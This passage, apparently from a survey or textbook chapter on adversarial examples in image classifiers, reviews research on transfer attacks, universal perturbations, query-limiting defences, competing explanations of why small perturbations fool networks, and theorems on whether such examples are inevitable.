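An attacker who already has a model for the same task does not need to query the model under attack. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested this with five ImageNet networks (VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three versions of ResNet) and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. In one set of tests, they computed each example on a single network and showed it to the other four. In another, they computed each example on four networks at once, maximising the average probability these gave to the target class,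 and tested it on the fifth.

| Computed on | Goal | Root-mean-square change (levels out of 255) | Success on a network not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | Any wrong class | 22.5–23.8 | 61–95% |
| Four networks | Any wrong class | 17.2–17.8 | 94–100% |
| One network | Chosen class | 22.9–23.6 | 0–4% |
| Four networks | Chosen class | 29.7–31.1 | 11–46% |

Untargeted examples transferred readily. Targeted examples usually fooled the new network too, but they hardly ever produced the chosen answer unless Liu and colleagues had computed them on several networks. Even then, much of the success may have come from similarities between the networks. When the unseen network was a ResNet, the four networks used for the attack included the other two ResNets, and 38–46% of the examples produced the chosen label. The rate was 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet, which had no closely similar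 networks in the group.

These perturbations are also large. A change of 23 levels is more than 13 times the average change in the "ostrich" photographs of 2013. Liu and colleagues could fool a single network with changes below 2 levels, but those examples transferred poorly to other networks.

The researchers then sent their pictures to Clarifai's general image-labelling service, without knowing its model, training data or full set of labels. Of the targeted examples computed on four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the true content, and 18% received labels close to the target. For those computed on VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. The researchers judged closeness themselves. For example, they altered a picture of a viaduct to get the label "window screen", and the service returned "window" and "wall".

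### What makes an attack transfer?

Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles. For one photograph, they also mapped the labels each network gave across a flat slice through the input space. The boundary around the correct label was in nearly the same place for all five networks, which helps to explain why a large enough step away from the original photograph fools several of them. Further out, the networks gave different wrong labels, and each gave at most 21 of its 1,000 possible labels across the whole slice. A step that fools two networks is therefore unlikely to make both give the same wrong answer, unless the attacker has checked both. A later explanation is that different models rely on the same easily altered features of the data.

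The four-pixel classifier shows why transfer often takes a larger change. Suppose the surrogate's gradient has the right sign for the first three pixels and the wrong sign for the fourth. A shift of *s* per pixel in the surrogate's direction then lowers the cat's lead over the dog by 40*s* instead of 80*s*, so the attacker has to shift each pixel by just over 0.1, twice as far as with the true gradient.

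Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, identify two main factors in whether an attack transfers, which are the target's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. Their analysis covers poisoning as well as evasion, and experiments with a range of linear and non-linear classifiers support it. A linear target would be less vulnerable if all its weights were half as large but the cat's lead was the same, because every attack would then need twice the shift, however good the surrogate. Liu and colleagues' maps may illustrate the effect of the surrogate's complexity. VGG-16 had a small hole of wrong labels inside its region of correct labels, and none of the other networks had one. An attack on VGG-16 could stop in that hole and would then fail on the other networks.

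Transfer rates vary too widely for a single figure to mean much. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports rates from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the source model, the target model and the dataset. Liu and colleagues' networks date from 2014 and 2015, so their figures are weak evidence about today's commercial models.

### One pattern for most images

So far the attacker has had to compute a new perturbation for each picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that a single fixed pattern can change a network's answer for most natural images. They look for a pattern *v* such that

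C(x + v) ≠ C(x) for at least a chosen share of images x, with ‖v‖ ≤ ξ,

where ξ is the size limit. The algorithm goes through a set of training images one by one. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, it uses the DeepFool method to find a small extra change that does, and adds this to the pattern. If the pattern has become too large, the algorithm projects it back to the limit.

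According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), patterns limited to 4% of an image's norm changed the labels of about 80% of images or more. Under L-infinity, 4% of the full range is about 10 levels out of 255 for each pixel value. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports that about 2,000 training images were enough to make patterns that changed around 50% of labels on ImageNet networks, and that the patterns often work on other networks. An attacker could therefore compute one pattern on a surrogate model and add it to many pictures without sending test queries to the target.

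A single pattern can't fool a two-class linear classifier on pictures of both classes. The pattern (−0.06, 0.06, −0.06, 0.06) lowers the cat's lead over the dog by 4.8 in every four-pixel picture. The classifier then labels many cats as dogs, but it also becomes more certain about the real dogs. A pattern that changes most labels has to push pictures of many different classes out of their regions.

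### What can the model's owner do?

Hiding the scores makes attacks more expensive because they need more queries. In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, the median number of queries for a targeted attack was 11,550 when the attacker saw all the scores, 49,624 with only the top label and its score, and 2.7 million with the top label alone. The success rate fell only from 99.2% to 93.6% and then to 90%. They mention a Clarifai service that charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the three attacks would cost about $22, $113 and $6,500 per picture.

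Better label-only attacks have since narrowed the gap. In an untargeted attack on ResNet-50, HopSkipJump reduced the median L-infinity change to 0.057 after 1,000 queries and 0.017 after 5,000. Square Attack, which uses the model's scores, typically reaches 0.05 in 11 queries. Hiding the scores therefore still multiplies the number of queries by about a hundred, but a few thousand queries is not much of an obstacle. Targeted attacks remain harder, and HopSkipJump's median change for them was still 0.091 after 20,000 queries.

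A limit on queries helps only if it is strict. Chen and colleagues mention that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests per minute at the time. At that rate, 20,000 queries take 11 minutes, a full Boundary Attack of 1.2 million takes 11 hours, and 2.7 million take 25 hours. A limit of a few hundred queries a day would block or greatly slow most label-only attacks, but it would also affect ordinary customers, and an attacker could get around it by opening several accounts.

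The owner can also look for suspicious patterns of queries. Chen and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, treating many similar queries in a short time as fraud, which they say would filter out the less efficient attacks. HopSkipJump should be easy to recognise in principle, because it sends a hundred or more nearly identical pictures in each round. Square Attack's typical 11 queries would be harder to tell from normal use.

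A defender can also add randomness to the model's output. Brendel and colleagues explain that this severely hampers gradient estimates from scores, because those estimates depend on tiny differences. They expect attacks that use only labels to be less affected.

None of these measures affects an attacker who computes a picture on a surrogate and sends it once. To defend against transfer, the owner has to change the model, for example by training it on adversarial examples computed on several other models. Brendel and colleagues report that this training was highly successful against nearly all the attacks in a 2017 competition. But it doesn't stop an attacker from querying the model directly, as their own Boundary Attack does without relying on transfer.

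## Why do such small changes alter the output?

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in tiny, improbable pockets scattered densely through the space of images. This guess doesn't explain why training would create such pockets, or why an image made to fool one network often fools another. Researchers have since proposed several more specific mechanisms, which are compatible because a classifier can be fragile for more than one reason.

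### Many tiny changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to linearity rather than pockets. If an attacker changes each of a linear classifier's *n* input values by ε, in the direction that helps the attack, the score moves by εmn, where *m* is the average size of a weight. As *n* grows, the change to each value stays at ε, but the change in the score grows in proportion.

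A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values. Suppose every weight has a size of 0.01 and the attacker changes every value by one level, or 1/255. The score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the score is the lead of "cat" over "dog", that is enough to turn 99.7% confidence in "cat" into a tie. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only √150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 0.015, which would explain why noise does so little harm.

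Deep networks are nonlinear overall, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this also makes the networks easy to attack. Their main evidence is that the fast gradient sign method, which relies on a linear approximation, works. On CIFAR-10, changing each rescaled pixel value by at most 0.1 made a convolutional network misclassify 87% of images, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong answers. When they changed an image of a digit further in the attack direction, the logits changed almost linearly and the wrong label persisted over a wide range. This suggests that misclassified inputs fill broad regions of the input space rather than small pockets.

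Goodfellow and colleagues also suggest that adversarial examples transfer between networks because networks trained for the same task all resemble the same linear classifier. To test this, they computed adversarial digits on a deep network and showed them to two simpler models, a linear one and a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a particular point. Among digits that both the deep network and the simpler model got wrong, the linear model gave the same wrong answer as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. Guessing among the nine wrong digits would give 11%, so even the less linear RBF network agreed far more often than chance. They attribute this to a linear component in the RBF network's behaviour, but acknowledge that their hypothesis doesn't explain every shared mistake.

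Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the classifier's score for an unperturbed image also grows with the number of pixels, so the perturbation's relative effect does not increase. They enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51, and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took an L2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases if spread evenly.

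The objection is sound for these digits, but enlarging an image adds pixels without adding detail. In general, the effect of a small change depends on how closely ordinary pictures line up with the weights, not only on the number of inputs. In the example above, suppose pixel values typically differ from their average by 0.25. If those differences are unrelated to the signs of the weights, ordinary scores vary by only about 1, so a shift of 5.9 is much larger than the normal variation. If the differences follow the signs perfectly, ordinary scores reach about 376, and a shift of 5.9 is small by comparison.

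Tanay and Griffin also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each picture is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and give all pixels in the right half equal weight. An attacker can change its answer only by turning the right half from black to white, which also changes the true class. So linearity alone is not enough to cause adversarial examples. They add that the perturbations that fool linear digit classifiers are plainly visible and look like the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7, while those that fool deep networks look like faint noise.

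*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind the linear account. A ReLU network, the most common kind, is exactly linear within each of many small regions of input space. The paper found that a line in the fast-gradient direction crosses more of these regions than a line in a random direction, and concluded that the assumption is false. That conclusion is too strong, because a network's slope can barely change even across many regions. But the result fits the finding that attacks that recalculate the gradient at every step work better than single-step attacks.

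### A boundary that leans towards the data

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that real pictures fill only a thin sheet of the space of all possible images. A decision boundary can cross this sheet in the right place to separate cats from dogs, yet tilt so far that it lies close to the sheet everywhere.

Suppose two numbers, *u* and *v*, describe a picture. Cats have *u* = 1 and dogs have *u* = −1, while *v* stays within 0.001 of zero for both. A classifier with the score *u* has its boundary at a distance of 1 from every cat. A second classifier, with the score *u* + 100*v*, labels every ordinary picture the same way as the first, because 100*v* never exceeds 0.1 in size. But its boundary is only about 0.01 from a typical cat. An attacker can change that cat's label by lowering *v* by slightly more than 0.01, to a value outside the range found in ordinary pictures.

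Test accuracy is a poor indicator of such a tilt. Tanay and Griffin calculate the effect for normally distributed data whose variance in one direction is a millionth of its variance in the other. Increasing the boundary's tilt along the low-variance direction from 9° to 81° changes the labels assigned to only 0.2% of the data. Random perturbations are also unlikely to reveal the tilt, because in a high-dimensional space they rarely point towards the boundary.

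Fitting noise during training might tilt the boundary. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the pictures in their black-and-white problem with pure noise, so that no sensible rule could label them all. With regularisation, a penalty that discourages fitting every oddity in the training data, the weights stayed within 3° of the direction that joins the average pictures of the two classes. Without it, the classifier labelled all the training pictures correctly, but its weights turned by about 87°. Faint, noise-like perturbations, similar to those that fool deep networks, were then enough to fool it. On the digits, weakening the regularisation increased the angle from about 4° to 83°, and test accuracy was worse at the strongest tilts.

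They hypothesise that deep networks suffer from a non-linear version of the same overfitting, but their own experiments suggest that the explanation can't be so simple. When they rescaled the digits by two standard methods before training, test error fell slightly, to 1.2% and 1.5%, while the tilt increased to between 85° and 90°. For one of these classifiers, a perturbation of about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to change the output. A classifier can therefore perform well on new data and still be extremely fragile. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to defences by conjecturing that adversarial training removes the tilt.

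### Patterns that people don't see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the directions an attacker exploits are often useful for classification, whereas in the tilting account the direction *v* is useless for telling cats from dogs. Suppose nearly all cat photos contained a faint texture that shifted pixels by one brightness level, and nearly all dog photos contained its negative. The texture would predict the label well, so a classifier trained for accuracy would use it. People would not notice the texture, and an attacker who could change each pixel by two levels could replace the cat texture with the dog texture.

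Formally, a feature is a function *f* of the image *x*, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. If each image has a label *y* of +1 or −1, a feature is useful when the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation for each image. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

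Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist in real photographs:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled pictures.
2. For each training picture, choose a target class and add a small perturbation that makes the network give that answer.
3. Label the altered picture with the target class, so that a picture of a cat may carry the label "dog".
4. Train a new network on these pictures alone.
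5. Test it on ordinary, unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

They chose the target class either at random or by a fixed rule, such as one where every cat becomes a "dog". The table gives the new network's accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
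| Altered pictures, labels shifted by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The network in the last row scored 43.7% on ten classes. If it had learned from the visible content, it would have classified ordinary cats as dogs and gotten almost every test picture wrong. It must therefore have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for ordinary pictures.

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues changed the training data so that ordinary training would produce a robust network. For each training picture, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network had nearly the same internal activations for both. The adjusted picture contained mainly the features that the robust network used. A network trained in the ordinary way on these pictures had good accuracy both with and without an attack. When they instead matched the activations of an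 ordinary network, the newly trained network had good accuracy but almost no robustness.

The account also explains transfer, because networks trained on similar data should pick up similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to make the pictures with shifted labels, then trained five network designs on them. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

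### Do the perturbations really carry useful patterns?

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), one of several replies published in the journal *Distill* in August 2019, examined whether the perturbations might contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features. Goh took ten provably robust features from a linear classifier and trained a new linear classifier on those alone. With the random target labels, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, so robust features explain a fair part of that result. (Goh compares this with 88%, which is the ImageNet figure in the published table. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%.) With the shifted labels, it reached 6.8%, below the 10% expected from guessing, and Goh concludes that this version of the experiment is more reliable.

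*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) found a similar effect without perturbations. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training pictures it got wrong. A new network trained only on these pictures, with the first network's wrong answers as labels, reached 49.7% on the ordinary test set. Wallace sees both experiments as distillation, which copies one model into another by training the second on the first's answers. For example, a dog picture that the first network labels "frog" may have a green background, and the second network learns to associate green with "frog".

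In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept this description and say it supports them, because copying a network's features yields an accurate new network only if those features work on new pictures. This is a good answer to Wallace, but it means the experiment shows what the first network had learned and is only indirect evidence of what the data contain.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that carry no useful patterns. His attack on a network *f* minimises

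loss of *f* on (x + δ, target class) + average loss of ten other networks on (x + δ, true class).

The first term makes *f* give the target answer. The second term keeps ten separately trained networks correct, which steers the attack away from any pattern they share with *f*. Nakkiran then tested the resulting adversarial examples on a newly trained network not used in the attack, and repeated the relabelling experiment with labels shifted by one class.

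| Norm and attack | Success on *f* | Success on a new network | Accuracy after relabelled training, correct labels | Accuracy after relabelled training, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L-infinity, Nakkiran | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| L2, PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2, Nakkiran | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His examples fooled *f* nearly every time but rarely fooled other networks, and a network trained on them learned only to match the visible content to the wrong labels. Even when ordinary PGD under the L-infinity limit produced the examples, the new network relied more on visible content than on hidden patterns, so the balance between the two depends on the attack.

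Nakkiran also made a dataset in which no fragile pattern predicts the label. The pictures are all black (−1) or all white (+1) with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones. A shift of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test picture. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels. This is the same kind of overfitting that Tanay and Griffin described, but in a deep network.

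Ilyas and colleagues agree that some adversarial examples don't use non-robust features, which are useful but fragile patterns, and a footnote in their paper cites Nakkiran's examples. They claim that removing the bugs won't be enough to prevent adversarial examples while these features remain. Nakkiran's results don't contradict that claim, and the fact that his examples don't transfer to other models strengthens the proposed link between transfer and shared features.

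The formal definition has a flaw, however. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, pointed out that a feature can qualify as useful and non-robust by mixing a useful, robust part with a useless, fragile one. The tilted classifier's score, *u* + 100*v*, is an example. Ilyas and colleagues reply that their experiment excludes such cases. If an attacker lowers *v* on pictures of cats and labels them "dog", a new classifier trained on them gets *u* = 1 paired with "dog", and learns nothing that would help it with ordinary pictures.

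*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the patterns useful to a classifier are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

### More features than dimensions

A network often has to represent more features than it has dimensions. A ResNet-18 for ImageNet, for instance, computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 internal numbers. Some features must therefore share dimensions, so activating one slightly activates or suppresses others. Researchers call this superposition (Elhage et al., 2022). On ordinary inputs few features are active at once, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can make it large by activating features in combinations that never occur naturally.

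Suppose a network passes evidence for five classes through two internal numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a plane. It gives each class a direction in that plane, 72° apart, in the order cat, dog, frog, ship, truck. The score for a class is how far the point lies along that class's direction. One extra unit of evidence for "dog" increases the dog's lead over the cat by 0.69. One extra unit for "frog" increases that lead by 1.12, and one for "truck" reduces it by 1.12, although neither has anything to do with cats or dogs.

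Suppose a picture has evidence of 1.0 for cat, 0.5 for dog, 0.3 for frog and 0.3 for truck. The network classifies it as a cat, with a lead of 0.35 over dog. The attacker raises the evidence for dog and frog by 0.1 and lowers it for cat and truck by 0.1. This reduces cat's lead by 0.36, so the network classifies the picture as a dog. The evidence for cat is still stronger than for dog, at 0.9 to 0.6, and a network with five separate dimensions would still have classified the picture as a cat.

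Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied small networks of this kind. Each input value is evidence for one class, and the true class is the one with the most evidence, so they could check that an attack hadn't changed it. They derive the L2 perturbation that does most to raise class *k* over class *j*:

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_k − w_j),

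where W maps the inputs to the internal numbers and w_k and w_j are the directions for the two classes. In networks with 6, 30 and 90 classes and a third as many dimensions, the perturbations that PGD found matched this prediction with cosine similarities of 0.97, 0.96 and 0.92. That is weaker evidence than it looks. In a linear network the formula is just the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and PGD should follow it whether or not features overlap.

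They also found that the share of attacks that transferred from one network to another rose from 5% to 98% as the two networks' arrangements of features became more alike. Correlations in the data influence this arrangement, which would explain why networks trained on similar data share weaknesses.

Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers that had a narrow layer before the final scores, using four datasets of small photographs. They report that successful attacks have the structure their theory predicts. They describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples, and as a complement to the earlier explanations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) compared robust and non-robust models and found about twice as much interference between features in the non-robust ones. Adversarial inputs activated many interfering features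 in the non-robust models but not in the robust ones. This is only a correlation, since adversarial training may reduce interference and improve robustness in separate ways.

### Solutions that gradient training favours

Even when a robust network exists for a dataset, ordinary training may not find it. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and certain kinds of data. A ReLU unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise.

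The proof uses an earlier result about gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. If the training loss goes to zero, the weights approach, up to a scaling factor, a point that satisfies the standard optimality conditions for this problem:

minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ · N(θ, xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example,

where θ stands for all the weights and N is the network's output. In a linear classifier, small weights put the boundary as far as possible from the data, so this preference helps. The 2022 paper shows that in its setting every network that satisfies the conditions is non-robust, however many hidden units it has.

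A made-up example shows how a network with small weights can be easy to fool. Each picture has 100 pixels, all black (0) except for one white pixel (1). A white pixel among the first 50 means "cat", and one among the last 50 means "dog". A network with two hidden units can classify the pictures by comparing the total of the first 50 pixels with the total of the last 50. Its squared weights sum to about 28. An attacker can fool it by darkening a cat picture's white pixel by 0.02 and brightening each of the last 50 pixels by 0.02. The cat total is then 0.98 and the dog total 1.00, so the network answers "dog".

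A second network has one hidden unit for each pixel, and each unit responds only if its pixel is brighter than 0.5. An attacker has to change pixels by more than 0.5 to get a wrong answer. But the squared weights of this network sum to about 447, which is more than for the fragile network, so a preference for small weights favours the fragile network.

According to *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026), Frei and colleagues and Melamed and colleagues later found further settings in which gradient flow leads to solutions that are less robust than they could be. But Min and Vidal proved that shallow networks with a different activation function, a polynomial version of ReLU, reach robust solutions on clustered data. The bias toward less robust solutions therefore depends on the design of the network. These results all concern shallow networks and particular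 kinds of data, so they don't show how much the bias matters in a large image classifier.

### Which predictions separate the explanations?

All of these accounts predict that small perturbations exist, so finding more of them settles nothing. The accounts do disagree about the following questions.

| Question | Account that predicts "yes" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does adding pixels alone make a linear classifier easier to fool? | Linear | No, for the enlarged digits of Tanay and Griffin |
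| Can a network learn to classify ordinary pictures from perturbations under wrong labels? | Non-robust features | Yes with PGD, no with the examples of Nakkiran |
| Can changing only the data make ordinary training produce a robust network? | Non-robust features | Yes, in the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues |
| Can a network be fragile if no fragile pattern in the data predicts the label? | Overfitting, superposition | Yes, in the artificial tasks of Nakkiran and Stevinson and colleagues |
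| Does attack transfer depend on how networks arrange their features? | Superposition | Yes, in small synthetic networks |
| Can training yield a fragile network when a robust one fits the same data? | Training bias | Yes, by proof for some shallow networks |

The third and fourth results count against the claims that ordinary training is fragile on every dataset and that fragile patterns in the data are the only cause, respectively. Together, the tests make non-robust features the best-supported explanation for transferable attacks on ordinary image networks, because only that explanation predicted that a network could learn from the perturbations.

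How much each mechanism contributes in such a network is harder to establish because it depends on which attack finds the examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) therefore distinguishes examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Tanay and Griffin's most hopeful prediction was that suitable regularisation would remove the strongest adversarial examples from deep networks, but they said they didn't know how to regularise a deep network effectively, or whether it was possible.

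## Must every classifier have adversarial examples?

Better training might remove the overfitting and the fragile patterns described in the previous section. Some researchers argue that this wouldn't be enough, because in a space with thousands of dimensions almost every point lies close to any set that isn't extremely small. So unless the set of inputs a classifier gets wrong is extremely small, nearly every input lies close to one of them, whatever the classifier's design.

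### How far away is the nearest error?

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task in which a classifier has to determine which of two concentric spheres a point is on. One sphere has radius 1 and the other has radius 1.3.

Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong, and the space has 3,072 dimensions, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture. The errors are furthest from the other points, on average, if they form a cap around one pole. A point's height is its coordinate in the direction of that pole, which is 0 at the equator and 1 at the pole. The squares of a point's 3,072 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√3,072, or 0.018, in size. Heights roughly follow a normal distribution with that standard deviation. The top 1% of points start 2.33 standard deviations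 above the equator, at a height of about 0.04.

Nearly all points are close to the equator, so the average distance to an error is also about 0.04, while two random points are typically 1.41 apart. On an ordinary three-dimensional globe, the top 1% of the surface starts at a height of 0.98, more than 1.2 away from any point on the equator.

For any model with accuracy *p* on the inner sphere, Gilmer and colleagues prove that the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of

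Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where *n* is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. Higher accuracy increases this distance only slowly. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million raises Φ⁻¹(p) from 2.33 to 4.75, so it only doubles the distance.

The trained networks came close to this limit. In 500 dimensions, a network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points, but a gradient attack that stayed on the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18. With an error rate of one in ten million, the limit would be about 5.2/22.4 = 0.23, so rearranging the errors could not have increased the average distance much. Three network designs, including one with eight layers and 29 million parameters, followed nearly the same curve.

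But the theorem does not apply to a classifier with no errors. A network with a quadratic activation function, which suits this task, learned to separate the spheres perfectly when it had unlimited training data. When trained on only a million points, it still made no errors on random test points, but its boundary had the wrong width along most of the 500 axes, and an attacker could find errors.

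### Extending the argument to pictures

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a similar result for pictures whose *n* values lie between 0 and 1. They consider a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of all possible pictures. With at least the following probability, a random picture from that class is either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of a picture with another label:

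1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

U is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread over all possible pictures. If the class is spread evenly over half of them, U is 2, and at ε = 1 the probability is at least 99.94% in any number of dimensions. A perturbation of length 1, spread evenly over a picture's values, changes each value by 4.6 levels out of 255 in a CIFAR-10 picture and by less than one level in a 224 × 224 colour photograph.

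A second formula covers attackers who change only a few values. If U is 2, changing 117 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture is enough for at least 95% of pictures. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) describes a related result for *n*-bit inputs, in which an attacker who can flip on the order of √n bits raises the error rate from 1% to 50%. The guarantee is weak for L-infinity, and at the common CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 the formula above gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing.

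Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, don't need pictures to be spread evenly. They assume that a generator produces each picture from *d* random numbers with a standard normal distribution, and that the generator is smooth: moving the random numbers by a distance *r* changes the picture by at most L · r. If no label covers more than half of the pictures, the share of pictures within a distance η of another label is at least

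1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/2L²).

At η = 2L this share is 83%. If L is 1 and the pictures are scaled to the same average length as the random inputs, about √d, the perturbation is 20% of a picture's length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that when two classifiers rarely disagree, some perturbations change both their answers, which gives a theoretical reason why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers.

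The last two theorems cover every change of label, even when the true class changes too. They therefore apply even to a classifier that is always right, whose label changes only when the true class does. By the definition in the first section, a picture whose true class has changed in this way isn't an adversarial example. The theorems imply mistakes only if the distance is too small to change the true class. Gilmer and colleagues avoid this problem because their theorem measures the distance to actual errors.

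### Are real pictures spread out enough?

The guarantee for pictures disappears if a class is even slightly concentrated. Suppose 12 particular values of the 3,072 in a cat picture are always in the upper half of their range. The density U is then at least 2¹² = 4,096, and the formula gives no guarantee at ε = 1. If every value stays in one half of its range, the guarantee begins only at a distance of about 18, a third of the distance between an all-black and an all-white picture.

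Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that densities may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. They call the question of inevitability "ill-posed" because the limit depends on the data, the norm and the strength of the attacker. Tanay and Griffin had found that enlarging digits didn't make a linear classifier easier to fool. Shafahi and colleagues prove that enlarging them doesn't worsen the limit for classifiers in general, relative to the length of the picture. CIFAR-10 photographs were much easier to attack than enlarged digits with nearly the same number of values, and Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the photographs' greater variety.

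Researchers can estimate the limit from real data by looking for the best place to put a fixed share of errors. Gilmer and colleagues tried this on MNIST digits with a simple search. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) introduced a general method for any dataset and concluded that geometry alone does not explain why existing classifiers are vulnerable. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found much better placements by putting all the errors on one side of a flat boundary. The table shows what share of inputs is then misclassified or within the attacker's reach under L-infinity.

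| Data | Minimum share of errors | Budget | Within reach, 2019 method | Within reach, 2021 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1% | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |
| SVHN house numbers | 5% | 0.01 | 10.2% | 5.6% |
| Normally distributed values, 784 dimensions | 5% | 1 standard deviation | 89.8% | 26.4% |

A made-up example shows why small changes can move so few pictures into the region the classifier gets wrong. Suppose the average brightness of photographs has a standard deviation of 30 levels out of 255, and a classifier gets only the brightest 5% wrong. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8 levels can raise the average brightness by at most 8 levels. About 8.4% of photographs are then either misclassified already or can be made so. Points on a high-dimensional sphere don't spread this widely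 in any direction.

According to these estimates, a classifier with a 5% error rate could have a robust accuracy of more than 93.7% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. There is strong evidence that geometry alone doesn't rule this out, because one placement of the errors that achieves this accuracy is enough to show that the limit is at least this high. But Prescott and colleagues construct their hypothetical classifier from the correct labels, and they note that it may not be possible to learn one like it. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that a realistic limit must account for the labels as well as the distribution of the inputs.

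Other comparisons also show a large gap between the theoretical limits and actual networks. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an error set that contains 1% of MNIST digits and is on average 6.59 away from a digit. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance was only 1.3. For CIFAR-10, the limit from Fawzi and colleagues is that a change of at most 10% of a picture's length can alter the label of at least a quarter of pictures. The corresponding change was about 0.02% for two ordinary networks and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, concludes that the sphere result is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

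A robust classifier can exist only if the data has a particular structure. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have nearly all its pictures in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) explains that this concentration is not sufficient, because the classes must also be far enough apart.

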